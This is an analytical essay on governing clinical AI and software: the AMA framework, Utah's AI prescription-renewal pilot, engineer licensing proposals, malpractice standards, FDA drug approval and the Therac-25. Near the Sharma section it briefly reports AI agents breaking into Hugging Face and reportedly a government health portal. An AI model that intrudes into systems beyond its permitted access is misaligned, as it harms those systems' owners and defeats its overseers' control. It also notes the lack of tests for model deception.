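The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US doctors, published its own framework on October 13, 2026. *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the framework would let AI perform clinical functions only when evidence supports this and performance stays high. The framework's questions cover what an AI system may do, in which situations, and who is accountable. In a footnote quoted by Nonalgorithmic, the AMA defines licensure as permission for a system to work "in a defined clinical capacity, not licensure to practice medicine".

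An AI might get permission to adjust insulin doses for adults with stable diabetes, but it would need separate evidence to treat children. This is more like the permission a hospital gives a doctor to perform particular procedures than a doctor's broad license. It suits software with uneven abilities, but someone must define and test each function. A system that can do hundreds of tasks could need hundreds of decisions. This difficulty led academics to propose licensing.

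The AMA had been more restrictive earlier in the year. In March, a resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) called for model laws to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licenses for AI "providers". In June, according to the AMA, its delegates adopted policies under which AI should assist doctors and not make decisions autonomously. The October framework sets conditions under which AI could take over clinical functions, which is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the June policies.

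On October 29 the AMA added a brief on who should be liable. Muoio (2026), in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, says the brief divides responsibility among the parties involved in care according to each one's authority, information and ability to prevent harm. Developers would be responsible for the design, health systems for where and how they use the AI, and doctors for judgments they can meaningfully make.

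| | Doctor's license | Cicero's license | AMA's authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what receives it | A person | A company | An AI system, for a defined function |
| Main test | Degree, examinations and supervised training | Performance at least equal to a prudent human's | Evidence first, then continued good performance |
| Who answers for a mistake | The doctor, and often an employer | The company | Developer, health system or doctor, depending on what each controlled |

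The AMA's rule puts the cost on whoever could have prevented the harm, which is consistent with Shavell's theory. But an injured patient may not know whether the fault lay in the design, the hospital's settings or a doctor's inattention, and each defendant can blame the others. Cicero's act gives the patient one company to sue, which is simpler if the company can pay.

Both groups also have a stake in the outcome. Cicero wants new companies to enter the market, and the AMA represents the doctors those companies would compete with. Law360 reported that the AMA has also objected to guidance from the Federation of State Medical Boards, which the AMA's Jesse Ehrenfeld said would make physicians "solely liable" for harm from AI tools. Ehrenfeld's objection is fair where a doctor has no realistic chance to catch the error. A doctor who approves 300 AI decisions a day can't examine each one properly,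 and a rule that blames that doctor would give the developer little reason to improve the tool.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has begun a small test of autonomous care without creating a new license. On January 6, 2026, the state announced a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a startup whose AI questions patients and renews their existing prescriptions (Deseret News, 2026). The agreement covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and doctors must review the AI's output for the first 250 patients (*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026). The AI may not prescribe a drug for the first time. *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, an article by the law firm Quarles, explains that the state had to make special arrangements because most state laws are written on the assumption that a licensed human issues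 every prescription.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the program only after it was running, and on April 20 recommended suspending it immediately. The board argued that a renewal is a medical decision, because a doctor may need to change the dose, check for side effects or notice a conflict with a new drug. Without that check, patients might stay on unsuitable drugs for years. The board's letter did not report any injuries caused by the AI. The board's members belong to professions that the AI might partly replace, but that doesn't make their medical concern wrong, and the state could have asked for their views before the launch.

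In results from the first five months, released in May, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. So in six or seven of every 100 requests, the AI would have renewed a prescription that the reviewing doctor would not have. Doctronic had advertised a 99 percent match with doctors, but that figure was for treatment plans in general.

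The 91 percent agreement rate is hard to judge because the reported results don't show how often two doctors would agree about the same patients. Some disagreements may have been over paperwork and others over serious risks. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and people who see an answer before forming their own may be inclined to accept it. The state's artificial intelligence office has started an independent review.

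Doctors were still checking the AI's decisions in this phase, so the results don't directly measure how safe patients would be without those checks. The 250 reviews are also too few to reliably reveal rare dangers. If the AI made a dangerous mistake for one patient in 1,000, there would be a 78 percent chance that none of the 250 patients was affected. Among 100,000 patients, about 100 would be affected. This is a reason to keep reviewing a sample of cases after the first phase ends.

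### A license holder that cannot be questioned

Doctors who harm a patient may have to face the family, their colleagues and the board. They can feel ashamed, and they can lose their profession for good. An AI system has no career to protect, so a license can deter harm only through the company that runs the system. *Nonalgorithmic* objects that a company would hold the license under Cicero's act while software made the decision.

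A company can respond to the threat of losing its license, but it may have less to lose than a doctor because its owners could close it and start another. Cicero's August text requires criminal background checks on anyone who owns at least 10 percent of a company, but it does not expressly bar owners whose company has lost its license from applying again with a new company. A state could address this by holding named executives responsible, as the Grenfell Inquiry recommended for construction firms.

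Removing a dangerous AI could be easier than removing a dangerous surgeon. Duntsch moved from one hospital to the next, whereas a regulator could make a company switch off a faulty model everywhere in the state on the same day. But if that model treated a million people, they would all lose their provider at once. Cicero's act requires each company to plan for this, including moving patients' records within 72 hours, but patients would still need a new provider to write their prescriptions. Medical boards hesitate to suspend a single doctor, and a regulator might hesitate much longer to suspend a service that whole rural counties depended on.

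Investigators can ask an AI to explain its decision, but the explanation may not describe what actually produced the answer. Doctors' explanations can be unreliable too. But investigators can also test an AI in a way that is never possible with a doctor, by giving the same model the same case again with one detail changed, such as the patient's age or kidney function, and seeing whether the decision changes.

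That requires access to the exact version that treated the patient. Cicero's August text requires companies to keep every version for two years so that regulators can replay its decisions, but it exempts components that the company can't access and lists general-purpose large language models as an example. A company that built its service on another developer's closed model could therefore have a complete record of its own instructions but no copy of the model that made the diagnosis.

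## Licensing software engineers and AI engineers

Cicero's license would go to a company, and the AMA's authorization to an AI system. Another option is to license the people who build software, as states license the engineers who design bridges. Texas began doing this in 1998, but it made little difference, for reasons that are also relevant to newer proposals to license AI engineers.

### Texas from 1998

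Texas created its engineering board in 1937, after an explosion at a school in New London killed nearly 300 students and teachers, according to the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors. The board licenses Professional Engineers (PEs), who may offer their services to the public and seal designs. In June 1998 it became the first board in the country to recognize software engineering as a separate discipline. Speed (1999), a former executive director of the board, explains in *What Do You Mean I Can’t Call Myself a Software Engineer?* that Texas had already licensed some software engineers for almost four decades under other headings, such as electrical engineering.

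There was no national examination in software engineering, so the board relied on experience. Applicants needed a suitable degree, 16 years of engineering work (12 with an accredited engineering degree) and nine references, five of them from licensed engineers.

The law restricted both the work and the title. Writing software for machinery, electrical devices or power systems counted as engineering, so only people with a license or an exemption could do it. Writing a payroll or banking program usually did not count as engineering, because it did not require an engineering education. Anyone could do that work, but an unlicensed person who called it "software engineering" broke the law. Speed advised unlicensed employees to practice "title abstinence" by never calling themselves engineers outside their company.

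Four years later, two professors at Rice University in Houston reported that licensing had had practically no effect, good or bad (*A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, Communications of the ACM). None of their students had asked about it, and former students at Texas software companies had hardly noticed it. The professors had opposed licensing from the start, partly because they feared it would make universities standardize their courses, but they had not seen this happen. Rice did rename its software engineering course "software construction".

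### The industrial exemption

The main reason for the small effect is the industrial exemption, the rule in most US states that engineers employed by a company need no license. Texas adopted its version in 1965, after companies complained that the licensing requirement was unnecessarily restrictive. *The Texas Engineering Practice Act* exempts full-time employees who design the products their company makes, and it expressly counts software as such a product. A separate exemption covers federal employees. People who use these exemptions may not offer engineering services to the public.

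The usual argument for the exemption is that a manufacturer is liable for its products, so the public does not need to rely on each employee's qualifications. Someone who hires a consulting engineer has less protection, because the consultant may be the only person who checks the design. This argument is weaker for software than for most products, because American law often lets software makers avoid paying for the harm their products cause.

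The people who write the code for a car's brakes, an aircraft's autopilot or a pacemaker normally work for a manufacturer or one of its suppliers. A license requirement that exempts employees of these companies would therefore miss nearly all of them and apply mainly to independent consultants. Laplante, Kalinowski and Thornton also note in *A Principles and Practices Exam Specification to Support Software Engineering Licensure* that mandatory licensing applies to engineers who serve the public directly.

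Texas could close part of this gap without repealing the exemption. The act lets the board require a licensed engineer to design and seal certain products if this is necessary for public safety. The board could, for example, write such a rule for the software that controls elevators, though a rule covering aircraft or medical devices might conflict with federal law.

### Why the ACM opposed licensing

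Texas asked the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, the two main American computing societies, to help define what a licensing examination should test. The ACM's governing council voted in May 1999 to oppose licensing as premature. In June 2000 it withdrew from a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because the committee's work had become too closely tied to licensing, according to Communications of the ACM. The council also feared that people would take a license as an assurance that its holder could produce reliable software, and it thought engineers did not yet know enough to assure that.

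The ACM had meanwhile asked John Knight and Nancy Leveson to lead a task force on safety-critical software. Its members included an expert in certifying aircraft software, a vice president of a company that made implantable medical devices, a lawyer and an ethicist. They met licensing officials, regulators and supporters of licensing. In *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, Knight and Leveson report the task force's unanimous finding that requiring engineers who work on such software to become PEs would be neither practical nor effective.

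Their practical objections were:

- All PE candidates took an eight-hour examination on engineering fundamentals, including chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. Studying these would leave little time for computer science.
- Many software engineers had degrees from departments that could not get engineering accreditation, and many competent ones had no computing degree at all.
- Engineers might need a license in every state where their company had offices or sold the software.
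- Examiners typically took three years to update a test, while a license in most states lasted for life.
- After legal challenges from candidates, the examiners used only multiple-choice questions, which could not properly test skill in building safety-critical systems.
- Large projects involve designers, programmers, testers and managers, and it was unclear which of them would need a license.

They also doubted that licensing would protect the public even if someone solved these problems:

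- The industrial exemption and similar rules would excuse virtually everyone who wrote safety-critical software.
- Experts had not agreed on what such an engineer must know. An IEEE committee was compiling the essential knowledge for software engineering but had left out the special needs of safety-critical systems.
- The examination would test only minimal competence, because a harder one would exclude too many people from a field that was short of workers.
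- A PE license usually covers engineering in general and leaves its holders to judge which work they are competent to do.

Many of these objections apply to the PE system as it existed in 2002, and a legislature could have designed a different license. The exemption was a more basic obstacle, because even a perfect examination does nothing for safety if the relevant people don't have to take it. Knight and Leveson wanted people to evaluate alternatives to licensing, including regulation, technical codes, better education, pressure from insurers and independent inspection of the software.

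### An examination with 81 candidates

In 2006 Texas stopped granting software engineering licenses on experience alone, so until 2013 candidates had to pass an examination in another branch of engineering. From 2007 the IEEE Computer Society, the Texas board and two other engineering bodies worked with NCEES, the council that runs the national engineering examinations, on a test for software engineers. Candidates first took it in April 2013.

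By early 2018 NCEES had held the software engineering PE exam five times, for a total of 81 candidates. In April 2017 the exam had 15 first-time takers, while the chemical engineering exam had 317, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). NCEES reviews any exam that has fewer than 50 first-time takers in two consecutive sittings, and it dropped this one after April 2019. Tim Miller, its director of examinations, said it was hard to attract candidates when state boards were not regulating the profession.

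Few candidates took the examination because almost nobody needed the license. Their low number is not evidence that the examination was bad or that a mandatory license would fail. A software engineer can still become a PE by passing the computer engineering examination, which includes some software design. But IEEE-USA InSight points out that many competent software engineers are poorly prepared for the fundamentals examination that comes first.

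Jim Isaak, a former president of the IEEE Computer Society, wants NCEES to bring the examination back. In *Get Software Right*, he compares dropping it to giving up on licensing surgeons because too few took the test. He guesses that about 90 percent of software does not affect health or safety or create much liability, so a license would matter mainly for the rest, such as the software in aircraft and autonomous vehicles. But his plan also relies on employers to ask for licensed engineers, and few did while the examination existed.

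### Job titles in Canada

Ontario and British Columbia also opened their engineering licenses to software engineers in 1999. Ontario accepted people without an accredited engineering degree if they met its general criteria and either passed written examinations or had extra experience. The American system largely lacked such a route for people with unconventional training.

Canada's engineering regulators have also tried to stop unlicensed people from using the title "engineer". In 2004 a Quebec court fined Microsoft $1,000 over the title "Microsoft Certified Systems Engineer", which the company gave to people who passed its tests. Alberta's regulator went to court to stop Jobber, an Edmonton software company, from calling its employees software engineers. In 2022 technology executives complained to Alberta's premier that the restriction made it harder to compete with companies elsewhere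 for staff.

In November 2023 an Alberta judge refused to order the software company Jobber to stop using the title "software engineer" for its employees. He found that the employees were not practicing engineering as the law defined it and that there was no evidence of harm to the public. The province then changed the law to let unlicensed people use the title.

Restricting a title can prevent fraud if customers choose a supplier because of that title. Jobber's customers bought a program for running a small business and had little reason to care what its programmers called themselves. The restriction also would not have stopped anyone from writing the same code under the title "developer".

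### Registration in Britain after Horizon

British software engineers have been able to earn the title of Chartered Engineer since about 1990. This voluntary certification requires education, training, experience and an interview with experts, and holders can lose it for breaking the code of conduct. A British consultant writing alongside Speed's article reported that few software developers had applied after a decade. Employers did not ask for the title because few candidates had it, so candidates did not seek it.

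A scandal at the Post Office revived interest in registration. From 1999 the Post Office used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Faults in the system could make money appear to be missing. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of the people who ran its branches for theft and false accounting, and some went to prison. In 2019 a High Court judge found that Horizon had contained bugs that could cause such shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law to quash hundreds of convictions.

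That year BCS, the British computing society, called for people in important IT roles to register as professionals and answer to independent standards. A registered engineer who knew of a bug would have a duty beyond loyalty to an employer, and an outside body could investigate if the engineer kept quiet. This could matter a great deal when a court relies on an engineer's testimony that a system works.

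The Horizon prosecutions already involved licensed professionals. The Post Office's lawyers owed duties to the court and could lose their right to practice, but the prosecutions still went on for years. Registration for engineers might have exposed the software's faults sooner, but only if the engineers who knew about them had spoken up and someone had acted on what they said.

### Sharma's license for AI engineers

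Sharma wants to license everyone who builds commercial AI products, including the employees of AI companies. The proposal has no industrial exemption, so it would cover the people the Texas system missed. Congress would create a single federal board, because the same AI products are sold in every state.

The board would first decide which work counts as AI engineering. Sharma thinks training a model must count, but leaves the board to decide about tasks such as compiling the training data. She would exclude academic research and open-source contributions. Applicants would need formal training, with courses in safety, security and ethics, and would have to prove their competence.

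License holders would have to follow detailed technical and ethical standards. Sharma cites the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders as an example of how to write them. To write the manual, thousands of experts spent six years reviewing research, testing drafts and answering public criticism. AI standards could need updating much more often. Sharma accepts that the standards would be imperfect, but thinks even modest minimum requirements would prevent some of the worst work.

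A disciplinary tribunal with powers like a medical board's would hear complaints from colleagues and the public. It could act where courts cannot, because complainants would not have to show the concrete injury that a federal lawsuit requires.

Sharma proposes that whoever gives final approval to a product be responsible for all of it, from the training data to the safety tests. She bases this rule on the case of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, where two walkways collapsed in 1981 and killed 114 people. An engineer argued that each engineer on the project was responsible only for his or her own part. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers disagreed and held the engineer who had approved the final design with a seal responsible for the whole structure.

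In *Setting a Higher Bar*, Sharma (2023) thinks a license would also let AI engineers refuse an order that would make them break the standards, just as a hospital cannot make a doctor see twice as many patients if that would mean giving negligent care. She calls it a "trump card" in decisions about development. She expects employers to pay for their engineers' malpractice insurance, which would give managers another reason not to push them into careless work.

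An insurance policy for one engineer would not cover a loss as large as Delta's in the CrowdStrike outage. The threat to an engineer's career is probably the stronger incentive, because it works even on someone who could never pay the damages. But it works only if the tribunal is willing to act on it, and medical boards are often unwilling to do so.

Sharma proposes several safeguards against regulatory capture. At least half of the board's members would not be practicing AI engineers. The government would fund the board properly and open its disciplinary process to the public, and a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, could enforce the standards. These measures address known weaknesses of medical boards, but they do less to address the problem that only a few companies build frontier AI. Doctors on a medical board may come from dozens of hospitals and private practices,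 while most experts on frontier models could work for the same few companies.

Licensing companies instead of people might strengthen those companies further. Sharma points out that engineers could take their own licenses to a competitor or a new company. But a long and expensive training requirement would leave fewer people for a new company to hire.

Sharma restated the proposal in October 2026 in an interview with Gosier (2026), *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers*. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and reportedly into an Australian government health portal, and Sharma said she had not expected "rogue AI" so soon. She still wanted engineers to have a profession with its own disciplinary body, and to be able to object to an order without resigning. But she warned that this was "not a quick fix" and that engineers from different companies first needed ways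 to meet and share what they know.

A license that covered only commercial products might not apply to the people who built and tested an experimental agent like the one that broke into Hugging Face, depending on how the licensing board treated research inside companies. In the Law Gazette in 2023, Jacob Turner and Tristan Goodman proposed a broader rule for Britain that would cover anyone paid to develop AI, including company researchers and people working at nonprofits.

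### Malpractice without a license

The legal scholar Bryan Choi argues that courts should treat software developers as professionals even if they are not licensed. Under the "customary care" standard used in malpractice cases, a jury may ask only whether the defendant followed practices that others in the profession accept, whereas in an ordinary negligence case it can decide that a whole industry is careless.

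Suppose most companies test an update on ten computers, and one company does the same before releasing an update that crashes a million. A jury could decide under ordinary negligence that ten was too few, but the company would probably win under a customary care standard. Customary care can therefore protect developers as well as punish them, and it does little for victims if the usual practice is poor.

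In *Software Professionals, Malpractice Law, and Codes of Ethics*, published in Communications of the ACM, Choi argues for applying the customary care standard to software. Even careful developers leave faults in complex programs, and experts disagree about how best to prevent them. After an accident, a jury can easily mistake a reasonable choice for a careless one. Customary care would set a minimum level of competence while allowing for disagreement among experts.

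In Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, the case for treating AI developers this way is weaker. Choi applies three conditions:

| Condition for professional treatment | Software | AI, as of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The work depends on judgments that science cannot settle | Yes | Partly, since much of the training follows established mathematics |
| Those judgments often lead to bad outcomes | Yes | Yes |
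| Society would suffer without the service | Yes | Not yet |

AI developers still rely on judgment when they choose training data and the settings that control how a model learns. But Choi expects experts to agree on more of these choices as the science improves, and a jury could then apply the ordinary negligence standard. He also asks why society should trust AI developers to govern themselves when many leaders in the field say self-governance cannot work.

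For now, Choi prefers strict liability for AI developers. Early American courts applied strict liability to aviation, even though they saw its promise, and relaxed the rule as flying became safer and more common. AI has become more useful since 2024, and some patients in Utah already rely on it to renew prescriptions. If many more people come to depend on AI for essential services, Choi's third condition will no longer count against treating AI developers as professionals.

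Sharma replies that the lack of settled standards is a reason to create a profession, because its members would then have to develop them. She also thinks courts will not apply the malpractice standard until a license exists. Choi thinks the ACM's code of ethics will have little effect until courts recognize software as a profession and use the code as evidence of what its members accept.

Victims would usually do better under strict liability than under customary care, because they would not have to prove that an engineer had departed from normal practice. Congress could make AI companies strictly liable and still license their engineers. Victims could then collect from the company, and a licensing board could discipline careless engineers.

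### Warden's barriers and softer steps

In September 2026, Warden argued that the software industry needs much more regulation but that controlling who may write code won't work. He estimated that the United States has about two million software engineers, compared with 200,000 civil engineers, and noted that many programmers taught themselves. He added that software changes constantly and has no fixed location, that executives can overrule engineers, that many projects pass through so many hands that nobody clearly owns them, and that people in the industry value individual freedom and speed.

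He proposes steps that would not require a new license:

- Computer science students would have to agree to a code of ethics before they could graduate.
- The industry would create a voluntary accreditation for senior engineers, perhaps through the ACM.
- Health care and transport, which already have strong regulation, would try out new rules first.
- Each software project would have one owner who could veto decisions that affect safety.

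The idea of a single owner comes from Apple, where Warden says every task had a "directly responsible individual". He admits that an executive could still fire or replace the owner. But if the owner had objected in writing and cited a widely accepted code of ethics, victims would have better evidence for a lawsuit against the company.

Industry could start on much of this without Congress, but voluntary accreditation has failed to attract software engineers before. British employers never made chartered status worth having, and Knight and Leveson reported that people had largely ignored earlier American certificates. Warden's proposal that governments and other large buyers demand higher standards could help. If a health ministry bought only from companies whose senior engineers were accredited, companies would have a reason to pay for accreditation.

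### Three hard cases

Suppose a licensed engineer thinks an AI product is unsafe and refuses to approve it, but an executive wants to release it. The executive can release it anyway unless the law requires a licensed engineer's approval. Even then, the executive can look for another licensed engineer who will approve it. A clear standard would bind the second engineer too. For example, if the standard required a certain test and nobody had run it, every licensed engineer would have to refuse.

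An unclear standard would provide much less protection. If the company has ten licensed engineers, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of being willing to approve the product, the chance that at least one will agree is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 percent. That engineer might also be safe from punishment, because minority opinions that responsible experts support are acceptable under the customary standard of care.

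One remedy would be to require the company to tell both the licensing board and the next engineer about every refusal. Public companies in the United States already have to disclose certain disagreements with an auditor who leaves. Reporting would make a refusal harder to hide, and the replacement could not claim ignorance of it. The first engineer might still lose the job, so the law would also need to protect engineers from retaliation.

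In the second case, a self-taught volunteer publishes open-source code that a company later uses in a hospital's AI system. The volunteer would not need a license under Sharma's plan, nor under Turner and Goodman's, since nobody paid for the work. But under the Hyatt Regency rule, the engineer who approved the hospital system would be responsible for the volunteer's code as well. That seems sensible, because the engineer knows how the hospital will use the code and can test it or choose something else.

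The rule works less well if the volunteer publishes a complete AI model that anyone can download and run, because there may be no company that sells it and no engineer who approves it. Sharma says a profession could forbid its members to release highly capable models openly, and that Meta could not then order its engineers to do so. But such a ban would not stop people outside the profession, including developers in other countries.

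The volunteer might also want a job at an AI company. Requiring a degree from an accredited university would exclude someone who could already do the work. A board could, as Ontario does, let people without the usual degree qualify by examination or experience.

In the third case, an AI model writes the code and a licensed engineer signs it. PEs may already seal work that others did under their direction, and Texas lets an engineer's subordinates work without licenses if they are not in charge of the design. But if the model writes 10,000 lines in a day and the engineer can carefully check 300 lines an hour, checking all of them would take about 33 hours. The engineer could sign without reading most of the code, or the company could give up much of the speed it gained by using AI.

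A better rule would specify what the signature certifies. The engineer might confirm that the program had passed specified tests, that a person had read the parts that could injure someone, and that the company could quickly undo a bad update. A board could check those claims after an accident. The engineer would then be responsible for the process that produced the code, much as a food company's manager is responsible for a safety plan without personally checking every batch.

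Even that might not be enough for a frontier model, because researchers have no agreed test for whether it might deceive its users. An engineer could certify that the company had followed its safety plan but could not honestly certify that the model was safe. The ACM's council had the same worry about ordinary software in 2000.

### Which of the ACM's reasons still hold

Knight and Leveson's reasons have aged unevenly:

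| Reason against licensing | Does it hold in 2026? |
|---|---|
| The basic examination covers the wrong subjects | Partly. The version for electrical and computer engineers includes software but also power systems and electromagnetics. |
| Many good developers lack an eligible degree | Yes, though a board could accept other evidence of skill. |
| Engineers need a license in each state | Yes for PEs, but not under a federal license. |
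| Examinations go out of date | Yes, especially for AI. |
| Multiple-choice questions can't test the necessary skill | Less so. Doctors' examinations now include simulated patients. |
| It is unclear who needs a license | Yes, unless the law covers only those who approve products. |
| Nearly everyone would be exempt | Yes for PEs, but not under Sharma's plan. |
| Experts don't agree on what engineers must know | Less so for aircraft, cars and medical devices, which have detailed software standards. Yes for frontier AI. |
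| A test of minimal competence would do little | Uncertain. Examination scores predict deaths among doctors' patients, but nobody has shown the same for software. |
| One license covers all kinds of engineering | Yes for PEs, but a new license could have specialties. |

The reasons that depended on the design of the PE system are the easiest to address, since Congress could write a different law. Deciding who needs a license has become harder. In 2002 Knight and Leveson asked whether someone who used a spreadsheet or designed a website was practicing software engineering. Today a person with no training can ask an AI model for a working program, and a law requiring a license for this would be nearly impossible to enforce.

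A narrower law could require a license only for the person who approves software that could seriously injure people. It would cover far fewer than two million engineers and leave volunteers and hobbyists alone. It would also need to bar companies from releasing such software without that person's signature, because otherwise an executive could ignore the engineer. The law would work best for products such as medical pumps and car brakes, where engineers already have detailed standards to apply. For frontier AI, the person signing would have much less guidance.

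## Approval before sale: drugs, devices and medical software

The engineer who signs off a medical pump usually works for the company that wants to sell it. Drug law gives the final decision to a government agency instead. A company must convince the FDA that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it.

### How a drug reaches the American market

Development starts with laboratory and animal tests. The company sends the results to the FDA with a plan for testing the drug on people. It can begin 30 days later unless the FDA objects, though an ethics board must also agree to each trial. Human trials normally have three phases, for which the FDA gives these rough figures:

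| Phase | People in the trial | Main question | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | What dose is safe? | 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Does it seem to work, and what are the side effects? | 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Does it work, and do the benefits outweigh the harms? | 25–30% |

By these figures, only 6 or 7 percent of the drugs that enter human trials get through all three phases. In most phase 3 trials, researchers randomly assign patients to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment. The groups are otherwise alike on average, so a large difference in their health probably comes from the drug.

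The company then submits its data, and the FDA's doctors and statisticians reanalyze it. Inspectors may visit the factory and the hospitals that ran the trials. A standard review of a new drug takes about a year. The law requires "substantial evidence" that the drug works. This traditionally meant two good trials, though the FDA often accepts one with other supporting evidence.

Even a trial that gives a drug to 3,000 people can miss a rare side effect. A drug that seriously harms one patient in 10,000 has a 74 percent chance of harming nobody in a trial of that size. Companies must therefore report side effects after sale, and the FDA can order more studies, require warnings or withdraw its approval. These reports reveal an unusual injury more easily than an increase in a common one. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it in 2004, when a trial found that it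 raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Heart attacks are common in elderly people, so a doctor whose elderly patient had one had little reason to suspect a painkiller.

### How makers came to bear the burden of proof

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent. The company checked the mixture's flavor, appearance and smell but did not test whether it was toxic, and no law required such a test. The medicine killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The FDA could seize it only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

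Congress responded in 1938 by making companies submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. But a company could start selling after 60 days if the FDA had not objected, so the agency still had to find a reason to stop the sale. The Cicero Institute's automatic license for clinical AI would work similarly.

Thalidomide tested this arrangement. A German company began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60-day review period each time. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe limb defects in babies. Thalidomide injured more than 10,000 children worldwide, but only 17 known cases were in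 the United States, where the American company had given tablets to over 1,000 doctors in a loosely run trial.

A 1962 law ended automatic permission, so companies had to wait for FDA approval before selling a drug. They also had to prove that the drug worked and tell the FDA before testing it on people. The effectiveness rule would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. As with the St. Francis Dam, the thalidomide disaster led to some rules that addressed its causes and others that reformers already wanted.

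### Two ways for a gatekeeper to be wrong

An agency that decides which products people may buy can approve a harmful one, or it can delay or reject a good one. More testing makes the first error rarer and the second more common.

Suppose ten drugs are ready for approval. Nine would each save 500 lives a year, and one would kill 2,000 people before anyone noticed the danger. The agency can't tell which drug is dangerous, but another year of trials would identify it. Waiting would prevent 2,000 deaths but allow 4,500 others, so the agency should approve all ten now and watch them closely. If the dangerous drug would kill 6,000 people, the agency should wait.

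Officials are blamed more for approving a dangerous drug than for delaying or rejecting a good one. The victims of a dangerous drug can be identified, and a congressional committee can ask who approved it, whereas people who die waiting for a drug mostly never learn that it could have saved them. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA, complained in 1974 that he could find no case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug. An official who wants to avoid trouble will therefore ask for too much evidence.

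Patients can press regulators to make drugs available sooner. In October 1988 more than 1,000 AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency later created quicker routes for treatments for serious diseases. But this pressure depends on patients being organized and aware of a particular drug, so it doesn't arise for products that companies abandon because approval would cost too much.

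### What approval costs and what it prevents

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known estimate of the 1962 law's cost. American companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year afterward. Peltzman found little sign that the missing drugs were mainly ineffective. He estimated that, overall, the law hurt patients as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their medicines would have.

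Part of the fall probably had other causes. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas found in 1978 that research had also become much less productive in Britain, which had not copied the American rule, though the decline there was smaller. Peltzman's finding about ineffective drugs also looks doubtful. He judged drugs mainly by whether doctors kept buying them, but doctors can easily misjudge a drug when patients would have recovered anyway. The 1962 law made the FDA re-examine drugs that it had let onto the market since 1938. By 1984 the agency had found about 1,050 of some 3,440 products ineffective for every use their makers claimed.

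In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers with the money, and reviews became faster. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson et al., 2008) estimated that patients gained between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life from getting drugs sooner. Even if the faster reviews were to blame for every drug that companies later withdrew for safety reasons, the loss would have been about 56,000 years. Much of the delay before 1992 therefore seems to have come from a shortage of staff and to have protected few people.

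Hurried reviews may also miss safety problems. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. About a third later had a safety problem serious enough for a withdrawal, a prominent new warning or a public alert. These problems were more common among drugs that the agency approved close to its review deadline. Difficult drugs may take longer to review, so the deadline may not be the cause.

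The right amount of caution also depends on the disease. Trials normally accept about a 2.5 percent chance of concluding that a useless drug works. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat weighed the harm to patients from approving a useless drug against the harm from rejecting an effective one. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, they calculated that the best threshold was above 20 percent. For some milder conditions, it was below 2.5 percent.

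All of these studies compare stricter review with looser review, or slower review with faster. Nobody has measured the total benefit of requiring approval, because no comparable rich country lets companies sell new drugs without it. Part of the benefit is that companies must run large, expensive trials before they can sell a drug, and these teach doctors much more about it than experience would. Drug approval is therefore good evidence for the fourth premise in one respect, because it creates information that buyers could not get for themselves, but its delays have sometimes caused more deaths than they prevented.

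### The Therac-25

Congress gave the FDA broad authority over medical devices in 1976, when few of them contained software. The Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer, later showed that software could kill patients. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) recounts how the machine gave six people massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. At least three of them died from the radiation.

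The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target. The danger was that it might fire the strong beam without the target in place. An earlier model had separate electrical and mechanical safeguards against this, but the Therac-25 relied largely on its software.

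In Tyler, Texas, in 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, then corrected it to "e" for electrons. If the operator made the correction within about eight seconds, while the machine was setting its magnets, part of the program did not register it. The patient received the strong beam without the target in place. The screen displayed only "Malfunction 54", so the operator pressed a key to continue, and the machine fired again. In Yakima, Washington, in 1987, the fault was in a counter that returned to zero every 256th time the program increased it, and when the counter was at zero, the program skipped a check.

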